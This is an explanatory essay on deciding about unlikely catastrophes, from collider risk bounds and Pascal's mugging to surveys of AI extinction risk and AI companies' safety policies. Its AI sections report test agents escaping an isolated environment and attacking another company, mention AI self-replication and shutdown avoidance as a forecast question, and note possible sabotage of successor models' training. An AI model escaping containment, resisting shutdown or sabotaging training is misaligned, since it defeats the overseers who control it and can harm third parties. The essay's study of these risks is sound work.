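(5 × 10⁻⁶) / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

Kent thought the limit should be lower still, because societies usually consider one huge loss at least as bad as many small losses with the same total. Spread over the collider's ten years, the bound from Dar's group is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, which is two million times too high.

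The acceptable risk depends heavily on which policy one starts from. Kent also considered a simpler test, that the expected loss over the whole experiment should be well under one death. This limits the probability of catastrophe to about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 16,000 times looser than a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year for ten years. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an even looser test, which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent rejected this test, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

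Counting future generations makes the limit much stricter. Kent assumes that 10¹⁷ people could yet live on Earth, so including them multiplies the lives lost in an extinction by about ten million and lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year. He thinks future people should count equally, and British radiation policy also included a commitment to protect them at least as much as people alive today. But protecting people who will exist is different from counting it as a loss that others never will, and Kent concedes that it is hard to say who suffers that loss.

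His threshold also leaves out the benefits of the experiment. Kent answers that the physicists had called the risk negligible, and that benefits can make a risk worth taking but can't make it negligible. He admits that collider research might lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and that the chance of this need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. The research might also lead to a harmful discovery. At probabilities this low, many other remote possibilities that nobody has examined could matter as much as the danger under study.

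It is also hard to see how anyone could show that a risk is below 10⁻¹⁵. If the safety argument has even a one in a million chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below one in a billion, and that claim needs its own argument. Kent warns against giving up too early, but he accepts that a limit nobody could apply consistently would have to change. His figure is most useful as a check on consistency, because it shows how far the collider bounds, taken alone, fell short of the standard the same societies set for a waste dump.

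### The dismal theorem

Kent at least knew the size of the loss. The economist Martin Weitzman studied what happens when nobody knows how bad the worst outcome could be. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much a society should give up today to have one more guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. The answer is

E[M] = β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy,

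where y is the growth of consumption (measured on a logarithmic scale), f(y) is its probability density, β discounts the future and η measures how strongly people dislike risk. A large negative y is a collapse, and an extra unit of consumption is worth most to people who have almost nothing.

If growth follows a bell curve whose spread is known, E[M] is finite. But if people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, they can't rule out that it is much larger than it looks, so extreme outcomes become more likely than under any single bell curve. The distribution then has a "fat tail", meaning the chance of a collapse shrinks more slowly than exponentially as the collapse gets deeper. The value of an extra unit grows exponentially, so it eventually rises faster than the probability falls, which makes E[M] infinite. With more data, this happens only at deeper collapses,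 but E[M] is still infinite.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman assumed that consumption can't fall below some minimum, which he tied to the value people put on survival. His "dismal theorem" is that E[M] grows without limit as that value rises. Its two main assumptions are that nothing known in advance rules out a very large spread, and that people's aversion to losses stays proportionally strong down to zero consumption. He called the result a "generalized precautionary principle" and wondered whether taking it literally would halt all progress. Besides climate change, he thought it might apply to about half a dozen dangers, including strangelets, pandemics and "runaway computer systems".

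William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, thought the assumptions were too special. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he used two fat-tailed examples to show that a fat tail alone is not enough.

- In the first, a collapse to a tenth of any low level of consumption is about 316 times less likely than a collapse to that level, and about 32 times as bad. Each further step adds a tenth as much to the expected loss as the one before, so the total is finite.
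- In the second, each step is only 100 times less likely but 316 times as bad. Each adds about three times as much as the one before, so the total is infinite.

Nordhaus also found Weitzman's second assumption unrealistic. It implies that we should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of impact were 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, which no society would do. He added that the theorem does not include policies. If no policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes should not affect which policy we choose.

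Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of these objections in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He wrote that putting a floor under consumption easily removes the infinity, but that the result then depends on where the floor is. In Nordhaus's second example, for instance, lowering the floor from 1% of today's consumption to 0.1% more than triples the expected loss, and nobody has evidence for choosing one floor over the other.

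Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the choice of formula, but as Weitzman points out, removing it doesn't tell us what to do. In practice, we have to decide using what we know about the particular danger. Weitzman's climate figures, which he called "unbelievably crude", included a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by more than 7 °C, before counting slow effects such as thawing permafrost. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the top of its 90% range for the same doubling at 5 °C. That much warming would still be dangerous, but research had lowered the estimated chance of even more extreme warming.

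### Pascal's mugging and very small probabilities

Expected loss can also be a bad guide when somebody makes up the stakes. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines that an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which Pascal values at one happy day. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver. His expected gain is therefore 100 days, compared with the one day he gives up, so he hands over the wallet.

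A lower probability would not have saved him, because the mugger could have raised the offer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), pointed out that a few symbols are enough to write a number far larger than the number of atoms in the universe. A mugger can therefore increase the stakes much faster than a reasonable person can reduce the probability. One could reply, as with the dropped pencil, that refusing is just as likely as paying to bring a huge reward, but this works only if the two chances are exactly equal, since any tiny difference, multiplied by such a number, would decide the matter.

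An obvious remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of this, but it is hard to decide where to put the cutoff. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk such men ignored. Monton suggested about one in two quadrillion. The collider bound of one in fifty million would be ignored under Buffon's cutoff but not under Monton's.

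Whether a risk falls below the cutoff also depends on how we divide it up. Suppose we ignore any risk below one in a million, and a thousand laboratories each run an experiment with half that chance of causing a global disaster. Each experiment falls below the cutoff, but the total risk is about one in 2,000. We could apply the cutoff to the total instead, but then somebody has to decide which experiments to count together, and over how many years.

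Abandoning the cutoff also causes problems. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone certain of one more year of happy life. A devil offers to swap this for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%, so each seems worth taking. But after 50,000 trades, the chance of getting anything is below one in 10²¹. Anyone who stops along the way refuses an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Beckstead and Thomas call this "timid", and call taking every trade "reckless". The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

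In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel concludes that we may sometimes set the theory aside without being irrational. This is sensible advice about Pascal's mugger, but it doesn't tell us when to stop calculating. The post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* fairly complains that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument about a small chance and huge stakes. The bound on the probability of a collider disaster was 200 million times higher than the chance Pascal gave the mugger, and physicists could investigate strangelets, whereas nobody can investigate magic. If we can describe how an unlikely catastrophe would happen, we should at least investigate that mechanism before treating the probability as zero.

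### Three precautionary principles

The precautionary principle is supposed to help when nobody can calculate a probability at all. Its supporters mean quite different things by it.

The weak form of the precautionary principle, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Few people disagree with it, partly because it doesn't specify how much to spend or on what.

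The strong form of the precautionary principle requires precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and makes the activity's supporters prove that it is safe. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists endorsed a version of this in the 1998 Wingspread Statement.

The third form applies only to catastrophes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), building on John Rawls. He argued that we should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only when four conditions hold: we have no reliable probabilities, we care little about what we might gain beyond what the safe option gives us, the other options could have outcomes we could not accept, and those outcomes are realistic possibilities.

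Sunstein's main objection in *Laws of Fear* is to the strong form of the precautionary principle. He argues that acting and not acting both create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids both. For example, the strong form supports Japan's closure of its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident, since they might melt down. But the replacement fuel made electricity more expensive, and people heated their homes less. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) that this caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 large cities by 2014. Applied evenly, the strong form would therefore have forbidden the closures too.

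Daniel Steel replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a usable version of the principle must specify how serious the harm has to be and how much evidence there must be for it. The same version must not forbid the precaution it recommends. If several precautions pass this test, we should prefer the cheapest. For example, a version that covers only catastrophes with a scientifically plausible mechanism would recommend a ban on mirror bacteria. It wouldn't forbid the ban, because nobody has described a plausible way for the absence of mirror bacteria to cause a catastrophe.

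Steel's reply refutes the claim that every strict precautionary rule contradicts itself, but it is less helpful when both options could plausibly end in catastrophe. Ferret experiments with bird flu might start a pandemic, and Fouchier would say that without them we might be less prepared for a natural one. To choose between the options, we would have to raise the standard of evidence until only one of the two dangers met it, and we would then be comparing probabilities.

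### The argument from ruin

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, and four colleagues defended a catastrophe-only rule in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). Under their rule, no one should take an action suspected of causing severe global harm without near-certainty that it is safe. Their main reason is that a species cannot recover from extinction the way a gambler can recover from a small loss. If an activity carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin every year, humanity has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years of it, and that chance keeps falling towards zero as the activity continues. They would apply the rule only to harm that can spread through the whole system. They argue that nuclear power mostly falls outside it because an accident damages one region.

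One weakness of the argument is that it assumes the risk stays at the same level. If people learn from experience and halve the yearly risk each year, a risk that starts at one in 10,000 never adds up to more than about one in 5,000. Another is that inaction can also end in ruin, for example if people avoid a technology that could have stopped an asteroid. The rule also lacks a numerical threshold for "near-certainty". And because someone could always suspect a new technology of causing some harm, the rule needs a test of which suspicions are serious.

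Taleb and his colleagues applied the rule to genetically modified crops, where its missing test matters. They argued that engineered genes could spread worldwide, whereas natural changes are small and are tested locally. Weitzman had reached a different conclusion five years earlier, reasoning that wild plants have already competed against countless mutations, so a crop bred for traits that people find useful is unlikely to displace them. Decades of cultivation without a disaster are only weak evidence against a very rare one. But Taleb's group did not describe convincingly how an escaped crop gene could lead to humanity's ruin, whereas biologists have at least described, step by step, how mirror bacteria could.

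### False alarms and lost benefits

Opponents of precaution often say that it leads governments to regulate dangers that turn out not to exist, but most of the cases reviewed in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013) do not show this. For this chapter of a European Environment Agency report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as genuine only if a government had acted and the danger later proved unfounded. Among the cases that failed this test, some of the dangers were real, and scientists were still arguing about others. In some cases no government had regulated anything, and in others the actual complaint was that a precaution had replaced one risk with another.

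Only four genuine false alarms remained: the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, a maize disease and the American swine flu scare of 1976. The swine flu scare did the most harm. After a new flu strain killed a soldier in New Jersey, the government vaccinated about 45 million people. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing and occasionally fatal illness, for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

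The review shows that critics had used poor examples. But its 88 cases were ones that critics had called false alarms, not a sample of regulations, so 4 in 88 is not an estimate of how often precautions are mistaken. Dangers still in dispute may also turn out to be false alarms. Even a high rate of false alarms can be reasonable. If a disaster would cost 100 times as much as preventing it, prevention is worth paying for whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%, even though nearly 99 in 100 such precautions could prove unnecessary.

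When a precaution works, the warning that prompted it can look like a false alarm. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and programmers feared that these programs would fail when 1999 became 2000. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Countries such as Italy and Russia did much less and also had few problems, which is the best evidence that some of the money was wasted. But those countries depended less on old software and benefited from repairs by international suppliers. Some of the errors people missed were serious, including one in Sheffield that gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. So the danger was real, though nobody can say how much of the spending was necessary.

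The benefits people lose through delay are just as hard to see. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay in approving golden rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A, had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life in India over a decade. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover replied in 2016 that the rice was late mainly because breeders had not yet got it to grow well. If they are right, caution did much less harm than the estimate suggests. Either way, an assessment of a precaution has to include the people it leaves without help.

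### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible step can be worth delaying even if it looks good on average, because someone who waits can still use what they learn in the meantime.

Suppose a project is worth 10 if it is safe and costs 100 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 5%. Going ahead now is worth

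0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

A year's delay would reduce the benefit to 9 but allow a study that shows for certain whether the project is dangerous. If it is, nobody goes ahead, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, nearly twice as much as going ahead now. A less reliable study would still justify the delay if it gave no false alarms and had at least about a one-in-five chance of detecting a real danger. If the study would reveal nothing, waiting a year and then going ahead is worth only 3.55.

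The answer depends on whether the project can be reversed. If people could stop the harm early, so that a dangerous project caused a loss of 10 instead of 100, going ahead at once would be worth 9 and the study would no longer justify the delay.

People also use "wait and see" to mean postponing the precaution, and the same reasoning shows when that is safe. Weitzman thought it could work for pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, which leave the air quickly once emissions stop. By his figures, about 35% of added carbon dioxide is still in the air after a century and 20% after a thousand years, so by the time the damage is clear, it is too late to undo much of it. A self-replicating organism could be worse, because it might keep spreading after everyone had stopped making it.

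Waiting to learn more is less valuable if the only way to learn is to take the dangerous step, or if the delay itself does irreversible harm. For example, a patient who dies before a drug is approved does not benefit from what regulators learn later.

### When the rules disagree

Nearly every decision rule favours a ban on creating mirror bacteria. The expected loss is large even on a sceptic's estimate of one in 100,000, the benefits are modest, the mechanism is plausible, and biologists can learn more from harmless mirror molecules while they wait. Only someone who ignores probabilities below a cutoff as high as Buffon's would dismiss the danger. People who disagree about decision theory can therefore support the same ban, as long as delay does little harm and carries no catastrophic risk of its own.

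These rules give different answers for the collider. When the only bound on the risk was one in fifty million, expected loss and the value of waiting both favoured more analysis before the machine started, while a cutoff of one in a million favoured going ahead. The answer under Gardiner's rule would depend on whether a strangelet disaster was a realistic possibility, which most physicists denied. The choice of rule eventually became unimportant because better physics gave much stronger reasons to think the true risk was negligible.

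Bird flu research is a harder case because delay might also lead to deaths, and estimates of the danger differ by a factor of tens of millions. People who compare expected losses have to choose which estimate to use, while those who want to avoid the worst outcome have to decide whether a pandemic from a laboratory is worse than a natural one that the research might have helped to stop. A short pause to collect accident data makes sense under either rule, but only if laboratories actually collect the data.

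## How likely is an AI catastrophe said to be, and what are the numbers worth?

The paradoxes of tiny probabilities may matter little for AI, because most people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe don't think it is tiny. When AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024, the median answer for human extinction or something comparably bad was 10%, which is five million times the bound that Dar's group calculated for the Brookhaven collider.

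Prominent researchers disagree about whether AI is a low-probability risk at all. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public estimates of the chance of "doom" from AI, ranging from below 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of today's AI methods, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The people on the list don't all mean the same thing by "doom", but that can hardly explain a ten-thousandfold gap.

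### What changes at 10%

Doubt about an estimate of one in a billion nearly always pushes it up, but a larger estimate can move either way. Suppose an argument convinces someone that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 90%. They think the argument is 60% likely to be sound, and without it they would have said 5%. Allowing for argument failure, their estimate should be

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56.

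Someone else has an argument that the chance is only 0.01%, trusts it just as much, and would also have said 5% without it. That person's estimate should rise from 0.01% to about 2%. Doubt about the arguments moves both people's estimates towards the 5% they started with, and nobody has shown that 5% is the right starting figure.

The stakes are also large without exaggeration. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100. In a population of eight billion, that is an expected loss of about 30 million lives, not counting future generations. Of the estimates listed, only LeCun's falls below Buffon's cutoff of one in 10,000. The difficulty with the others is judging whether they are any good.

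### The survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run its survey four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the latest round, says the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026, more than 18 months after the respondents answered.

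On the main question, respondents gave a mean probability of 18.3% that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. He concludes that outsiders can't defer to a field whose members disagree.

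Only 10% of those invited responded, and worried researchers could have been more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers this objection using the 2023 round, in which 15% responded. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among people who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so people with a special interest in the danger can't have produced that result.

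This is a good defence of the sample, but it makes the answers less impressive as expert judgement. A researcher who can't remember thinking about a subject is not an expert on it, whatever else they have published. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures, so the survey is not evidence that thinking about the risk makes the worry go away.

The answer also depends on who is asked. The survey's organisers think it underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. One of those researchers, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). At a public event at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a slightly altered version of the survey question was 50.5% (*Views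 on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026), though people who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a survey of 241 language models. The match with the human median is not independent support for that figure, because the models learned from text that people wrote.

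### The forecasting panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity died within five years. The results are in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which does not state how many people answered or what share of those invited took part.

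Panellists forecast the chance of catastrophe in two scenarios. If AI progressed slowly and was only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI progressed rapidly and could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt.

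To turn these into one overall estimate, we would need the probability of rapid progress, which the Forecasting Research Institute initially misreported. It had asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched reality. The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as the probability of the scenario. It corrected the wording after critics objected in the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. The two quantities can be very different. If every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, they would also be certain that most of the panel would not choose it.

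### How definitions move the answer

A third group of experts seems far more pessimistic. In late 2025, researchers at MIT asked 272 specialists to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds and showed them their peers' reasoning. The specialists judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Only nine of the specialists came from leading AI companies, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The group seems more pessimistic largely because of what it counted as a catastrophe.

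| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 10% |
| Forecasting panel's experts, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 2% |
| Forecasting panel's experts, if progress is rapid | The same | 2100 | Median 10% |
| Forecasting panel's experts | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Median 62% |
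| MIT's specialists | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |

A loss of $100 billion, about five times what Americans reported losing to cybercrime in 2025, would be serious, but far less so than the end of humanity. Headlines that report both kinds of result as "the chance of catastrophe" therefore compare very different things.

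Even the question about extinction is ambiguous, because it also covers permanent disempowerment. Grace thinks respondents may have assigned only a small share of their probability to literal extinction, since some wrote about other outcomes. If so, multiplying the 10% by the world's population would overstate the expected deaths.

Small changes in wording can also produce inconsistent answers. In 2023 a third version of the question asked only about disasters caused by people's inability to control AI. The median answer was 10%, twice the median for the general question, even though the general question covered all disasters AI might cause. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group's answers can't both be right. In the latest survey, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042.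 When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098.

Grace also doubts that the researchers' figures are high merely because they answered in percentages instead of odds. She argues that someone whose real estimate was one in a million would probably round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and it is even harder to see how confusion could produce the many answers above 10%. Her argument seems right, though only a test on AI researchers would settle it.

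### What the two sides disagree about

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people from both sides of the disagreement to work together to find its source, a method called adversarial collaboration. The concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The institute described the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

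Participants looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the two sides. After weeks of discussion, neither side had moved much towards the other.

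The groups were closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. So the sceptics accepted that AI could do serious harm, but mainly doubted that it would end humanity this century.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found a similar pattern in public debate. They used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and causal claims. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

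The reasons people give on a podcast may not be the ones that convinced them. Still, both studies suggest that evidence could in principle narrow the gap, because the dispute is more about what will happen than about what matters. But little of the decisive evidence will arrive soon, and short-range forecasts haven't shown who the better judges are either. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later.

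### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that three ways of justifying a probability all fail for AI.

One way to estimate the risk is to count past cases, but people disagree about which past events resemble the arrival of advanced AI. The risk looks low if we compare it with earlier inventions, none of which has wiped out humanity, but high if we compare it with the arrival of a more capable species, which has often been fatal for other species.

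Another way to estimate the risk is to calculate it from a theory, but there is no accepted theory of how an advanced AI system would behave or how societies would respond to it.

That leaves personal judgement, which nobody can check. Tournament organisers often score a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 1% when the true chance is one in a million will almost certainly lose only 0.01² = 0.0001 points, so their score would hardly show that their forecast was 10,000 times too high.

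Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a stranger's guess is not one. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were negligible. Some AI researchers share their doubts about the numbers. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, some of whom said too little was known to make an estimate, but three mathematics professors at one Swedish university gave estimates of 60% to 80%.

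Grace replies that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that lets companies go ahead is betting that the harm will be small enough, even if no official writes down a probability. She adds that people used to claim confidently that nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction, and that the surveys refute this.

Both replies are correct, but neither shows that 10% is a better guess than 0.38%. How much this matters depends on how burdensome the policy is. Suppose a safety rule would cut the risk by a tenth and both figures referred to everyone dying. The rule would save about 3 million expected lives on the lower estimate and 80 million on the higher one, so it is worth having either way if it imposes little burden. A long halt to AI development could lead to many deaths by delaying new medicines. A 26-fold disagreement about the risk could change whether such a halt is justified,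 and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest for decisions of this kind.

Low estimates are also easy to misuse. Some members of the forecasting panel doubted that AI would ever kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Their forecasts assume that governments will act, so the low estimates are not a reason for governments to do nothing.

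### Could anyone calculate a "Compton constant"?

Max Tegmark, who had earlier tried to bound the risk from colliders, wants AI companies that plan to release an all-powerful system to first calculate the chance that it will escape human control. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he called this chance the "Compton constant", after the physicist who supposedly set a risk limit for the first atomic test. Tegmark's own estimate was 90%. He hoped that if several companies agreed on a number, it would create the political will for international safety rules.

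He is right that a company should offer more than "we feel good about it", but no available model can support the number he wants. His paper with three MIT students modelled contests in which a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one. Such experiments can show which supervision methods work better in a game, but using them to estimate the risk to humanity still requires a guess about how closely the game resembles the real situation.

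A simple calculation shows how much those guesses matter. For a catastrophe, somebody must build a sufficiently powerful system, people must lose control of it, and they must fail to regain control before the damage is permanent. If the evidence allows anything from 10% to 90% for each step, given the steps before it, the total could be as low as

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or as high as

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73.

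This range, from 0.1% to 73%, includes most of the estimates people had already given without a model. Several companies might agree on a figure within it, but only because they made the same assumptions.

Engineers can measure some of the early steps toward a catastrophe. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. With enough incidents and records of normal use, analysts could estimate how often systems exceed their limits. They could not use those records to estimate how often this leads to a permanent loss of control, because that has never happened. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had much better theory for whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere,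 but they still calculated a ratio of energies rather than a probability.

### What the public thinks

YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo in October 2025, and 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same survey, 63% thought it likely that people would lose control of AI.

These answers are hard to take as probabilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely AI was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, they gave it a 35% chance. If most people thought AI would probably destroy humanity, they should have given this far smaller event a chance above 50%. The samples were different and the YouGov question had no deadline, which may explain part of the conflict. But people can also answer "somewhat likely"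 to express unease.

Coleman and colleagues asked Americans about extinction from any cause and found that people can worry about a danger without treating it as a priority. A poll that measures only whether people are worried about AI can't show how they would rank it against healthcare or the cost of living.

Support for slowing AI down is high in surveys. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a poll in which 83% of Americans wanted to regulate or slow AI development, and 65% said American companies should pace themselves even if China would not agree to do so. The poll was by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted AI safety rules even if they slowed development.

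It is less clear that respondents saw this as a sacrifice. Only 17% of American adults in a 2025 Pew survey expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts. People who expect little benefit from AI would probably not see slowing it as much of a sacrifice. To measure willingness to make sacrifices, pollsters would have to ask about higher taxes, more expensive services or the loss of tools people use, such as chatbots, which 85% of chatbot users in the YouGov survey found at least somewhat helpful.

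People who fear extinction from AI may be consistent when they ask a chatbot to draft an email, though SmarterArticles presents this as a puzzle. One person who gives up chatbots has almost no effect on the risk, but the same person could sensibly vote for limits that apply to everybody.

In a survey described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of the American national security professionals who took part put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded and which has called for a pause in AI development, supported the survey.

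### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argue that speculation about extinction distracts from discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to workers' rights. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then said how worried they were.

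The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

AI researchers also seem able to worry about both present harms and extinction. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI system with the wrong goals. Portfolio cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher can think extinction has a 10% chance and still be more troubled by something that is already happening.

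The experiments are good evidence that readers don't have a fixed amount of worry to share out. They don't rule out concerns competing for a legislature's limited time or a foundation's limited budget. Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals felt shortly after reading a few headlines, not which bills legislators took up or which research received money.

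## Which practices from earlier cases carry over to AI?

Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe, but five practices that would have improved many of the earlier decisions also make sense for AI: publishing the safety argument before acting, setting the acceptable risk in advance, using reviewers with no stake in the outcome, relying on independent lines of argument, and naming the finding that would stop the work. By November 2026, AI companies had made the most progress on publishing their reasoning, while Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had withdrawn its clearest promise to stop.

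The companies set out most of their commitments in safety policies they write themselves. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve such policies. Some developers also borrow the safety case from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

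### Publishing the argument before acting

Brookhaven published its committee's report before starting the collider, which let Kent find its mistakes. Anthropic now publishes similar arguments. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) deals with misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It divides the argument into eight claims that critics can challenge one at a time. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities.

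The timing of publication is less satisfactory. A collider has a first day of operation, but an AI model can be dangerous when a company trains it, uses it internally or releases it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, requires a risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model. If a riskier model is in use only inside the company, Anthropic has 30 days after recognising this to publish its analysis. Yet Anthropic expects the near-term danger of sabotage by AI to be greatest inside AI companies, where models could tamper with the training of their successors. The public may therefore see the analysis only after the most dangerous step has begun.

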